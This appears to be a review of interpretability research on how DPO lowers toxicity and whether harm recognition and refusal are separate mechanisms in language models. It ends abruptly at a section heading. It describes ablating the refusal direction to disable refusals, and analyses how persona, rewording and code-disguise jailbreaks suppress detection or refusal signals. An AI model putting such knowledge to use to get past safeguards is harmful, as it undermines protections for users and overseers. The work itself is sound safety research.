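A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to see what information they contain. Lee and colleagues ran 561,808 online comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, through GPT-2 and averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the tokens in each comment. Their probe is a list of 1,024 weights, W, whose product with that average separates toxic comments from the rest. They trained it on 90% of the comments, and it classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly.

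The accuracy shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but GPT-2 might not use that information when it generates text. To test this, the team treated W as a direction and subtracted it from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. The toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.453 to 0.245, with little loss of fluency.

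### How one neuron promotes a word

Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. In GPT-2 medium this part has 4,096 neurons per layer. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector v, which is what it adds to the residual stream. For a residual stream x, the feed-forward part adds

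Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation. The function g leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values close to zero.

To pick the next word, the model compares the residual stream with a vector e for each word in its vocabulary. When a neuron adds mv, it multiplies a word's weight in that choice by exp(m e · v). If e · v is 0.5 for an expletive and 0 for "cow", an activation of 4 raises the odds of the expletive against "cow" by a factor of about 7.4. With the same value vector, an activation of 0.4 raises them by a factor of only 1.2.

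We can therefore find which words a neuron promotes by computing e · v for the whole vocabulary and ranking the results. Lee and colleagues did this for the value vectors that most resembled the probe. Several promote curse words. Others promote insults such as "delusional" and "arrogant", words of shame such as "coward", or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

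### What training changes

The team then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of continuations, with each pair starting from a Wikipedia sentence. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 while the probe was used to steer it towards toxic text. The model learned nothing about declining requests from these pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208. Before training, GPT-2 continued "You are such a piece of" with an expletive, and afterwards it continued with "work".

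Training added a fairly consistent offset to the residual stream that reached the toxic neurons. This offset made x · k smaller, so the neurons became less active and contributed less to the choice of words. The toxic value vectors themselves barely changed, and all the model's parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values.

The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, even though most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. This happened because most neurons are inactive on any given token, and GPT-2's version of g gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If the activation is −0.1 and the value vector has shifted by −0.02 along the offset's direction, the shift adds +0.002 in that direction. Thousands of such contributions are enough to move the residual stream away from the region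 where toxic neurons become active.

Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the capacity for toxic text without removing it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports a similar result in Pythia 1B, another small model, whose internal layers promoted toxic words about as strongly after DPO as before. The two versions differed only in the last three layers, where the probability of toxic words dropped from 0.16 to 0.13.

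Lee and colleagues also offer their result as an explanation of why jailbreaks work on aligned models. The result shows that a trained model can keep an ability it no longer displays. But a jailbreak has to get past a refusal, and GPT-2 had never learned to refuse, so applying the result to jailbreaks is a large step.

### The effect is spread across many more neurons

The original account attributes most of DPO's reduction in toxicity to a few toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that these neurons explain only a small part of it. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier work, is also a co-author. The team repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and on three larger models, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of the four had been trained as an assistant.

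Their main test was activation patching, in which they set chosen neurons in the original model to the average activations they have after DPO and changed nothing else. If those neurons were responsible for the improvement, the patched model should be about as non-toxic as the DPO-trained one. Patching the 256 neurons most similar to the toxicity probe reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The original explanation therefore accounts for the largest share of the effect in GPT-2, the model it came from, but misses most of the effect even there.

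Yang and colleagues then measured how much each neuron pushed the residual stream along the toxicity probe before and after DPO. In Llama, 239,460 neurons, slightly more than half, pushed less towards toxicity after DPO. The team sorted these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO.

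| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | What DPO does to the activation | Share of these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Lowers it further | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Raises it | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues considered only neurons of the kind in the first row. The last two rows contain neurons that suppress toxic language. When Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of some of these neurons' value vectors, the reversed vectors promoted curse words. So when such a neuron becomes more active, curse words become less likely.

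The percentages are shares of neurons and don't measure how much of the fall in toxicity each group caused. To measure that, the team patched the groups one after another. Llama's toxicity score, this time from a classifier called Detoxify, started at 0.496. It fell to 0.488 after the first group in the table was patched, 0.465 after adding the fourth, 0.391 after adding the second and 0.278 with all four. DPO itself reached 0.241. Most of the drop came with the last two additions, but a different order might have divided it differently.

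The four groups are probably best understood as a way of tallying the changes. Yang and colleagues selected neurons whose push towards toxicity had fallen, and a neuron that points towards toxicity can hardly meet that condition unless its activation falls. The match between a neuron's orientation and its change therefore follows largely from the selection. One would also expect the groups to have nearly equal shares if the changes had little to do with what each neuron does, because about half of Llama's neurons had negative activations to begin with. Consistent with this, the correlation between a neuron's change and its similarity to the toxicity probe was 0.001 in Llama, and the researchers call the changes largely random.

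The remaining correction is still substantial. In every model, DPO made between 42% and 48% of neurons push more towards toxicity, and toxicity fell because the others slightly outweighed them. Tiny adjustments of this kind are also enough without any training. When the team changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, in the direction the table would suggest, the toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, though the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less accurate.

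### Words and requests

In all these experiments, training changed which words are likely to follow a given context. The context does not have to contain a request, so the change can appear where there is nothing to refuse. For example, given only the word "Holy", GPT-2 continued with an expletive before DPO and with "cow" afterward.

Harm refusal depends on the request as a whole. "How do I get into this account?" contains no offensive words, but it may be harmless or harmful depending on whose account it is. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in activations that precede the reply. In their study of 14 languages, Wang and colleagues scored refusal from the reply's first token, by comparing the probability of typical refusal openings such as "Sorry" with that of all other tokens.

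Refusal and toxicity reduction also seem to depend on different layers. In each of three chat models, Orgad and colleagues looked for the shortest run of layers in which damaging the refusal parameters disabled refusal as thoroughly as damaging them throughout the model. The run was five to seven layers long, or 11% to 16% of the total, and lay around the middle of the model or somewhat later. The toxicity reduction that Yang and colleagues measured generally grew towards the final layers. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, but Orgad and colleagues used a chat version and Yang and colleagues used one without assistant training. The comparison is also imperfect because Yang and colleagues took their probe from the last layer, which may exaggerate the importance of the layers near it.

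The best argument for separate machinery is that DPO made four models less toxic even though none of them had assistant training and the training pairs were only continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Toxicity reduction therefore doesn't need a refusal mechanism. The two could still become connected when a developer trains one assistant for both.

The contrast in timing also has exceptions, because models can refuse after an answer has begun. Orgad and colleagues gave chat models harmful requests along with the opening of a compliant answer, which should have bypassed any decision made beforehand. Qwen 2.5 14B still refused or added a warning 87% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 35% of the time.

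### Why the contrast is not proof

Research on toxicity has mostly given unfinished sentences to models without assistant training, while research on refusal gives requests to chat models. If the two find different mechanisms, the behaviours may differ, or the difference may come only from the models and prompts.

The methods also differ, which can make the mechanisms look less alike than they are. Describing toxicity reduction in terms of hundreds of thousands of neurons and refusal in terms of one direction mixes two levels of description, because a direction in the residual stream is itself a sum of contributions from many neurons and attention heads. Toxicity looks much more like refusal when both are described as directions. Yang and colleagues got 63% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma by subtracting only the probe direction from the last layer.

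A single direction may also be too simple to describe toxicity. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three directions, roughly for strong curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another. Which neurons count as "toxic" therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of probe, just as the number of refusal directions depends on how researchers look for them.

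*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to provide more direct evidence for separation. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which cover both abusive language and dangerous help. They then ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. When they copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, into the model as it was before DPO, this reproduced over 90% of the safety improvement. The top neurons promote words and symbols with no obvious connection to safety. One promotes words about food, another conjunctions and a third closing brackets.

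Chen and colleagues contrast this with the toxic vectors in GPT-2 and suggest that broad safety training involves more complex mechanisms than toxicity reduction does. How each team chose its neurons could explain the difference equally well. Lee and colleagues picked neurons for their similarity to a toxicity probe, so toxic words were bound to be prominent on their lists. Chen and colleagues picked neurons by how much they had changed. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that using this method on GPT-2 would also have turned up many neurons with no obvious link to toxicity. The safety score Chen and colleagues used also combines different kinds of harm, so it cannot show which neurons affect refusal and which affect tone.

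### The missing comparison

A fair test would measure a direction for toxic generation and the refusal direction in the same chat model, then intervene on each. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several come close.

The closest evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who found a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and writing harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, damaging the parameters for harmful answers cut the harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04, while the refusal rate rose from 85% to 99%. Damaging the refusal parameters cut refusals to about 10% or less but left the model able to write harmful answers. Less than 3.3% of the parameters in the two sets combined belonged to both. Damaging parameters that the team had identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech, so writing hateful text on request seems to depend partly on the same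 parameters as other harmful help. The harmful answers in the study were replies to harmful requests, so it is unknown whether those parameters also affect unprompted rudeness.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, ablated the refusal direction in three chat models and tested whether the models agreed with toxic statements about demographic groups. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than before, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. The researchers conclude that removing refusal does not uniformly make a model more toxic. However, this test measures a model's opinions more than its language, since a model can agree with a bigoted statement politely.

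In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal direction with directions for other traits. The direction for anti-LGBTQ answers pointed partly the same way as the refusal direction. If a single disposition against harm were behind both, we would expect them to point in opposing directions. The anti-LGBTQ direction, too, came from multiple-choice answers and not from abusive text.

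*From Directions to Cones* (2025) tried to find a toxicity direction by applying difference-in-means to toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. When the researchers ablated the resulting direction, the model stopped refusing outright but still would not produce toxic text. They had apparently picked up part of the refusal mechanism, which is an easy mistake to make in a chat model because the model has learned to refuse toxic input. This suggests why it is difficult to compare toxicity and refusal inside a model.

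To avoid this, researchers could derive the toxicity direction from the model's own rude and civil replies to harmless prompts, and the refusal direction from requests that don't involve abusive language, such as requests for malware. They would then ablate each direction and measure both behaviours. The case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger if each ablation changed only the corresponding behaviour. If either ablation changed both, the link between an abusive character and harmful compliance that OpenAI's toxic persona feature suggests would look more general.

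## The view that they are separate: recognising harm and refusing

Other researchers argue for separation by dividing harm refusal into two parts, recognising that a request is harmful and declining it. On their account, a model could recognise a harmful request and still comply, or refuse a request that it treats as harmless. "Recognising" here means only that something in the model's activations distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and, ideally, that changing it also changes what the model answers when asked whether a request could cause harm.

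The main work on this is *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025). They studied three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families.

### Two positions in the prompt

Before a chat model processes a request, software wraps it in a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, where the template ends. Both sets of activations are computed from the complete request.

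The team chose these positions because the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing template tokens were missing. This suggested that refusal might form at those tokens, after the model has processed the request.

Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so in ordinary cases we can't tell recognition from refusal. The researchers therefore looked at the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful instructions and, separately, for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average the mistakes were closer to.

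| Mistake | Closer to, at the end of the instruction | Closer to, at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, accepted | Refused harmful instructions | Accepted harmless instructions |
| Harmless instruction, refused | Accepted harmless instructions | Refused harmful instructions |

A model's activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the chat template group by whether the model is about to refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found comes from the tokens after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1.

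Part of the clustering evidence is weaker than it looks. For the first position, the team sorted requests by how the models responded without the closing template tokens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this step on 18 models and found that removing those tokens mostly makes the models incoherent. With the tokens removed, Llama 3 8B seemed to accept 226 harmful requests instead of 39, but the share it actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 requests to 23. Most of the 226 apparent acceptances were therefore replies that merely lacked a refusal phrase.

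### The reply inversion task

Steering provides causal evidence, but adding either direction to the activations makes all three models refuse harmless instructions, so this result alone doesn't show that the two directions are distinct.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to opposite answers. After the user's instruction, they ask whether the prompt could cause harm and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that treats the instruction as harmful should produce a word of agreement, while a push towards refusal should produce a word like "No".

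The unsteered model answers "No" for an instruction about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as if the model judged the instruction harmful, while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction because the answer was already "No". An instruction about making a bomb is a better test because the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes this answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction does too, although "No" taken literally means that the bomb is harmless. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

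These results are hard to explain with a single quantity. If both directions caused refusals by raising the same quantity, and the answer to the added question also depended only on that quantity, then both directions would push the answer the same way. However, one pushes it towards "Certainly" and the other towards "No".

The effect has been harder to reproduce in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a version of the task in which adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with a random direction of the same length as a control, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe", so the replication depends on the Qwen result.

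### Is "No" a refusal?

When the team presented the work online, a reader objected to how it had labelled the results. The plots for the inversion task show a "refusal rate", but this is the share of "No" replies, which answer the question rather than decline to answer it. The reader thought the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal here, which casts doubt on whether it mediates refusal at all. The reader accepted that the experiment still shows a difference between the two directions.

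One of the authors agreed that the plotted figure was the rate of "No" answers. The author described "refusal direction" as a functional name, since steering along it makes the model decline or produce other words that express refusal, depending on the context. On this account, the direction may act quite shallowly, by making typical refusal words more likely. The author left open whether language models have any general concept of declining to answer or whether their refusals consist only of producing such words.

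The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt did not ask for "Certainly" or "No". The author expected that the steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No".

The objection seems right about what to call "No", but it does little to weaken the case that recognition and refusal are separate. The argument against a single quantity depends only on the two directions moving the answer in opposite ways. The objection does mean that the task compares recognition with a tendency to use refusing words, which is less than a decision to withhold help.

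### One refusal, many kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise reports that refusal directions for harmful requests are highly consistent across tasks. In that study, ablating one shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

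Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, examined the first point in more detail by computing directions for seven categories of harmful prompt at 39 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. The directions never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed close together, while those for privacy violations and, to a lesser extent, hate speech stayed further from the direction for harm in general. Supervised fine-tuning moved these two somewhat closer to the rest but did not remove the gap.

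The directions for recognising harm vary more across categories than the directions for refusal, which fits a model that represents many kinds of harm but has roughly one way of refusing. If recognition and refusal were the same property, their directions should vary to the same degree.

### A test across 15 models

Mishra and colleagues ran the most thorough independent test of the two positions. A harm score can correlate with a model's refusals without measuring them, because whatever makes a request look harmful also makes models in general refuse it. To address this, they compared models that disagree about which requests to refuse.

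Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let π(A) be the chance that A's harm score is higher on a prompt that A refused than on one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. The test statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores depend only on the prompt, and in the same way, Π is zero, because B answered every prompt that A refused. If π(A) is 0.7, for example, π(B) must be 0.3. If each score instead depends on its own model's decisions, both values can be 0.7, which makes Π 0.4.

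The harm score's median Π over 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word gave 0.45. The harm score at the end of the instruction is therefore nearly independent of the particular model's decision, as Zhao and colleagues had claimed. It was least independent on harmless prompts, where the scores of six of the 15 models still partly followed their own mistaken refusals.

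One prompt from the study that illustrates the two positions asks for four synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answers it, but the score at the end of the instruction classifies it as harmful, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refuses it, and only the score at the end of the template classifies it as harmful, which matches the model's mistaken refusal.

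The Llama example also points to a limit of the harmfulness direction. A program that only counts words would pass the disagreement test perfectly, because its output doesn't depend on what any model decides. To test whether the activations contain more information than word counts, Mishra and colleagues reworded 2,248 requests so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. They then measured how often a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%.

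| Method, trained on 4,000 examples | Harmful request scores higher |
|---|---|
| Comparison with average activations, as in Zhao and colleagues | 65% |
| Word-counting classifier | 75% |
| Classifier using a general-purpose summary of the text's meaning | 79% |
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 81% |

The simple comparison did worse than counting words, and the best linear probe did about as well as a classifier that never used the chat model. But the probe had a clear advantage in all 15 models on harmful requests embedded in a persuasive argument. So the models have a signal about harm that is distinct from refusal, but much of it seems to reflect how the request is worded.

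### Recognition without refusal

If recognising harm is separate from refusing, recognition should remain when refusal is absent. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this in 12 small models, three versions from each of four families. In each family, one version had no assistant training, one was the finished assistant, and one was an assistant with its refusal direction removed.

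Averaged over the 12 models, a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Removing refusal changed this figure by at most 0.3 percentage points. The versions without assistant training did nearly as well, so the distinction between harmful and harmless requests doesn't depend on learning to refuse.

Word choice could also explain some of this success. Maruyama and Pace found that their harm directions scored around 0.9 on the same measure (where 0.5 is guessing) even near the start of training, when OLMo had learned almost nothing. When another model reworded the test prompts, these early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores on the reworded prompts were high by the end of training. The finished model had apparently learned something about harm beyond the vocabulary of the examples.

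Llorente-Saguer also measured an angle of about 73 degrees between the harm and refusal directions, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. But angles alone are weak evidence. Llorente-Saguer built both directions from harmful and harmless prompts, changing mainly which tokens the activations came from, and concludes that such methods find a direction specific to the procedure, not a unique feature of the model. The finding that models still recognise harm after refusal is removed is better evidence because it involves an intervention.

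*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports a similar gap between recognition and refusal for harmless questions that have no answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction in the activations separates such questions from answerable ones, but the models often answer the unanswerable ones anyway.

### When each part forms in OLMo 3

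Reblitz-Richardson studied when recognition and refusal develop, using OLMo 3 7B because its developer has released versions from throughout training. The work covers moral content in general, including harm. Reblitz-Richardson represented this content with three directions computed from moral and neutral texts, including stories about moral choices, fables and everyday judgements. These directions span a space called the moral subspace.

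Early in pretraining, after 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity between the moral subspace and its final pretrained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. The pretrained model also has a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at the point where an assistant would begin its reply, but that direction's similarity to the finished assistant's refusal direction is only 0.155, about twice what chance would produce. Pretraining therefore supplies a weak precursor, and later training builds most of the refusal direction.

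Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 is a little unfair, because the first is the similarity between stages of pretraining and the second is the similarity between a pretrained model and a finished assistant. Supervised fine-tuning also rotates the moral subspace, lowering its similarity to the pretrained version to 0.757, where it stays. It is fairer to compare 0.757 with 0.155, and the difference is still large.

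Ablating the refusal direction in the finished model reduced refusals from 25% to zero, while the moral judgement score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. This is a clear single dissociation, although the model refused only a quarter of the requests before ablation, so its refusal rate could not fall far.

### What refusal depends on

In a further experiment, Reblitz-Richardson tested which moral content affects the refusal decision, using 42 pairs of similar requests with opposite moral character, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to manage it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request in a pair into the model's run on the other, then measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction and along a direction for moral approval or disapproval.

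The copied part covered more and more directions of moral content. The table shows the effect as a share of the effect of copying the full activations.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Copying the harm direction alone had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of any set of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and makes little use of the model's other moral distinctions. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the overall gap between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so there may be no gap.

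In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying moral content had nearly the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), and the harm direction alone accounted for less (0.59). Ablating refusal also lowered the accuracy of moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.604, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.747. In this model, refusal and moral judgement share something that the ablation damages.

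This seems to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's finding that recognition survives the removal of refusal, since the four model families in that study included Llama 3.2. But that Llama was much smaller, and Llorente-Saguer checked whether a researcher could still find the distinction in its activations, whereas Reblitz-Richardson scored the model's judgements. The information could remain in the activations after the model has become worse at using it.

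Results from the other two models don't show which pattern is typical. In Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal depended on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it depended on moral content as broadly as judgement did. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the refusal direction resembled the harm direction more than other moral content, but this is only a correlation. The separation between refusal and broader moral judgement is therefore well supported in one model and contradicted in another.

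### Nearly at right angles, but connected

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied harm recognition and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialised subnetworks. The researchers used pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages.

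In the middle of the network, the harm direction was almost the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and about 0.95 among the Indian languages. The researchers then compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. That difference grew towards the last layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction throughout, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

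Even so, steering showed that recognising harm influences refusal. When the researchers added the harm direction in a middle layer at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the malicious prompts that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of malicious cases. Adding the harm direction at a single step had no lasting effect, because the change faded within about two layers.

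Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam's weaker refusals in Indian languages are not due to a failure to detect harm. An earlier study of 14 languages by Wang, Wang and colleagues had attributed weaker refusals to poor recognition of harm. The Sarvam data partly support that explanation, because the harm signal was considerably stronger in English, and strengthening it in the other languages restored many refusals. A model may detect harm in every language, but the signal may be too weak in some of them to trigger a refusal.

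### Harm or alarming words?

The strongest claim of separation would be that refusal responds to something other than harm, such as alarming vocabulary. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* comes close to claiming this. It raises the possibility that a single "harmfulness direction" is an artefact of confusing a text's register (its style and tone) with its content. However, the paper derives its refusal direction from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, so one would expect that direction to reflect register.

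*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested the claim more directly by varying harm and alarming wording independently. Kwon fixed the list of alarming words and the labels before looking at any results, then gave 120 prompts of each kind to Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A probe also used the model's activations to score how harmful each prompt appeared, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | Refusal rate | Average harm score |
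|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

The model refused every harmful prompt with or without the alarming words, and in a regression on both factors harm had more than twice the weight of wording (5.12 against 2.20). Its refusals therefore depend mainly on whether a prompt is harmful. Alarming words cause many mistaken refusals, but the 59% figure probably overstates their effect, because the two groups of harmless prompts came from different datasets and differ in more than vocabulary.

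Because the refusal rate was already 100% for harmful prompts, the test could not have detected a small effect of wording on them. Kwon repeated it on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often, and found that wording had a small effect and harm a much larger one. The model refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of harmless prompts with alarming words.

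Kwon originally concluded that refusal responds to a separate feature, because an earlier analysis found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between a direction for harmful content and one for refusal. Kwon withdrew the claim after the later test showed that mistaken refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had made the two directions look less alike. This should make us cautious about the similar figure of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues report for Llama 2, though the inversion task also supports their view.

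The test counts against the idea that refusal is independent of harm, but it doesn't show that recognising harm and refusing are the same, since refusal can depend on recognition and still be a separate step. The third row of the table gives some support for the distinction, because the model refused most of those prompts although their average harm score was low.

### Why this does not separate toxicity from refusal

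These studies divide harm refusal into recognising harm and refusing, and neither part is toxicity reduction. The experiments measured whether a model refused or how it judged the request, not how civil its replies were. Maruyama and Pace found an unusual harm direction for hate speech, but it too concerns what users ask for.

One could test whether recognising harm is connected to toxicity by adding the harmfulness direction while a model answers harmless questions and scoring the replies for abusive language. If the replies stayed civil, this would separate recognition from toxicity, but it would not show whether refusal and toxicity share a mechanism.

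## The view that they are linked stages of one process

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, something still has to connect them. On the third view, a model detects harm in a request, forms a refusal because of it, and then puts the refusal into words. Jailbreak resistance is how reliably these stages stay connected when someone tries to defeat them, so it is a property of the connections rather than a third mechanism. It also differs from refusal, since a model can refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still have connections that fail under attack.

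For a harmful request, the view amounts to

P(refuse) = P(detect) × P(form | detect) × P(express | form)

where the vertical bar means "given". If all three factors are 0.99, the model refuses 97% of the time. An attack that cuts any one of them to 0.1 brings this down to about 10%, and the attack success rate alone would not reveal which one it was. Toxic language has no obvious place in this chain, unless the model's character affects one of the links.

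Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this account in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. Simple classifiers using early-layer activations distinguished malicious requests from normal ones with over 95% accuracy, even in models without assistant training. The team then used each model's output step to turn middle-layer activations into words. In chat models, these words had a negative or positive tone, which later layers turned into the opening of a refusal or an answer. Models without assistant training showed no such pattern, so the team concluded that safety training builds the link between detection and refusal and that jailbreaks disturb it.

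Their evidence that models still detect harm in a jailbreak is weaker. A classifier was able to sort prompts into jailbreaks, plain malicious requests and normal requests, but it could have done so even if jailbreaks only looked unusual.

Daniel Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction to the early-layer features that most influence it. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. This roughly fits a detection stage that feeds into refusal and sometimes mistakes harmless content for harmful.

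### Three attacks, three patterns

*HARC*, short for "harmfulness and refusal coupling", gives the most developed version of the account. The researchers measured how three types of successful jailbreak affect the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreaks give the assistant a persona, rewrite the request in innocent-sounding terms, or disguise it as code. Like Zhao and colleagues, the researchers measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the chat template. They also built a second harmfulness direction from the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless answers.

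| Input | Harmfulness, in the prompt | Refusal, in the prompt | Harmfulness, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Innocent-sounding rewrite | Negative | Active | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate |

The persona attack fits the linked-stages view best, because the model detects harm but the refusal signal does not follow. With code, the detection itself seems to fail.

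The rewriting attack is a problem for the paper's explanation. The paper reports that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but this attack succeeds with that direction active. The results from Qwen 2.5 7B also fit this explanation poorly, because the persona attack and the rewriting attack both worked on that model while leaving both directions at moderate to high levels.

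Several explanations could reconcile the account with these results. Refusal might depend on both signals together, so a strongly negative harmfulness signal could outweigh an active refusal signal. The refusal direction might also be a poor measure of the decision, since the team computed it from harmful and harmless prompts and it may partly track how such prompts are written. Or the model might form a refusal internally but not express it in its output. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations because they are averages over prompts, taken without any intervention.

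### Recognition that comes late, or not at all

The last column of the table suggests that a model can miss the harm in a request but register it while writing the answer. The HARC team argues that this recognition comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying. Their measurement somewhat favours this conclusion because they plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which shows that the signal appears but not that it lasts. The models that Orgad and colleagues tested sometimes backed out or added a warning after starting to answer, so late recognition can still be useful.

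It is also unclear how often models recognise harm in a request but fail to act on it. Mishra and colleagues compared the harm signal at the end of the instruction with each model's own refusals. They set the signal's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The signal flagged 23% of the reworded harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. Persuasive framing weakened the signal in all 15 models. If models usually detected harm but failed to refuse, the signal should have flagged more of the reworded prompts than the models refused, so for many disguises the failure seems to be in detection.

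A different way of reading the signal might do better, although the linear probe that Mishra and colleagues trained only matched the models' refusals overall. It worked better on persuasive framing.

### A persona that blocks refusal

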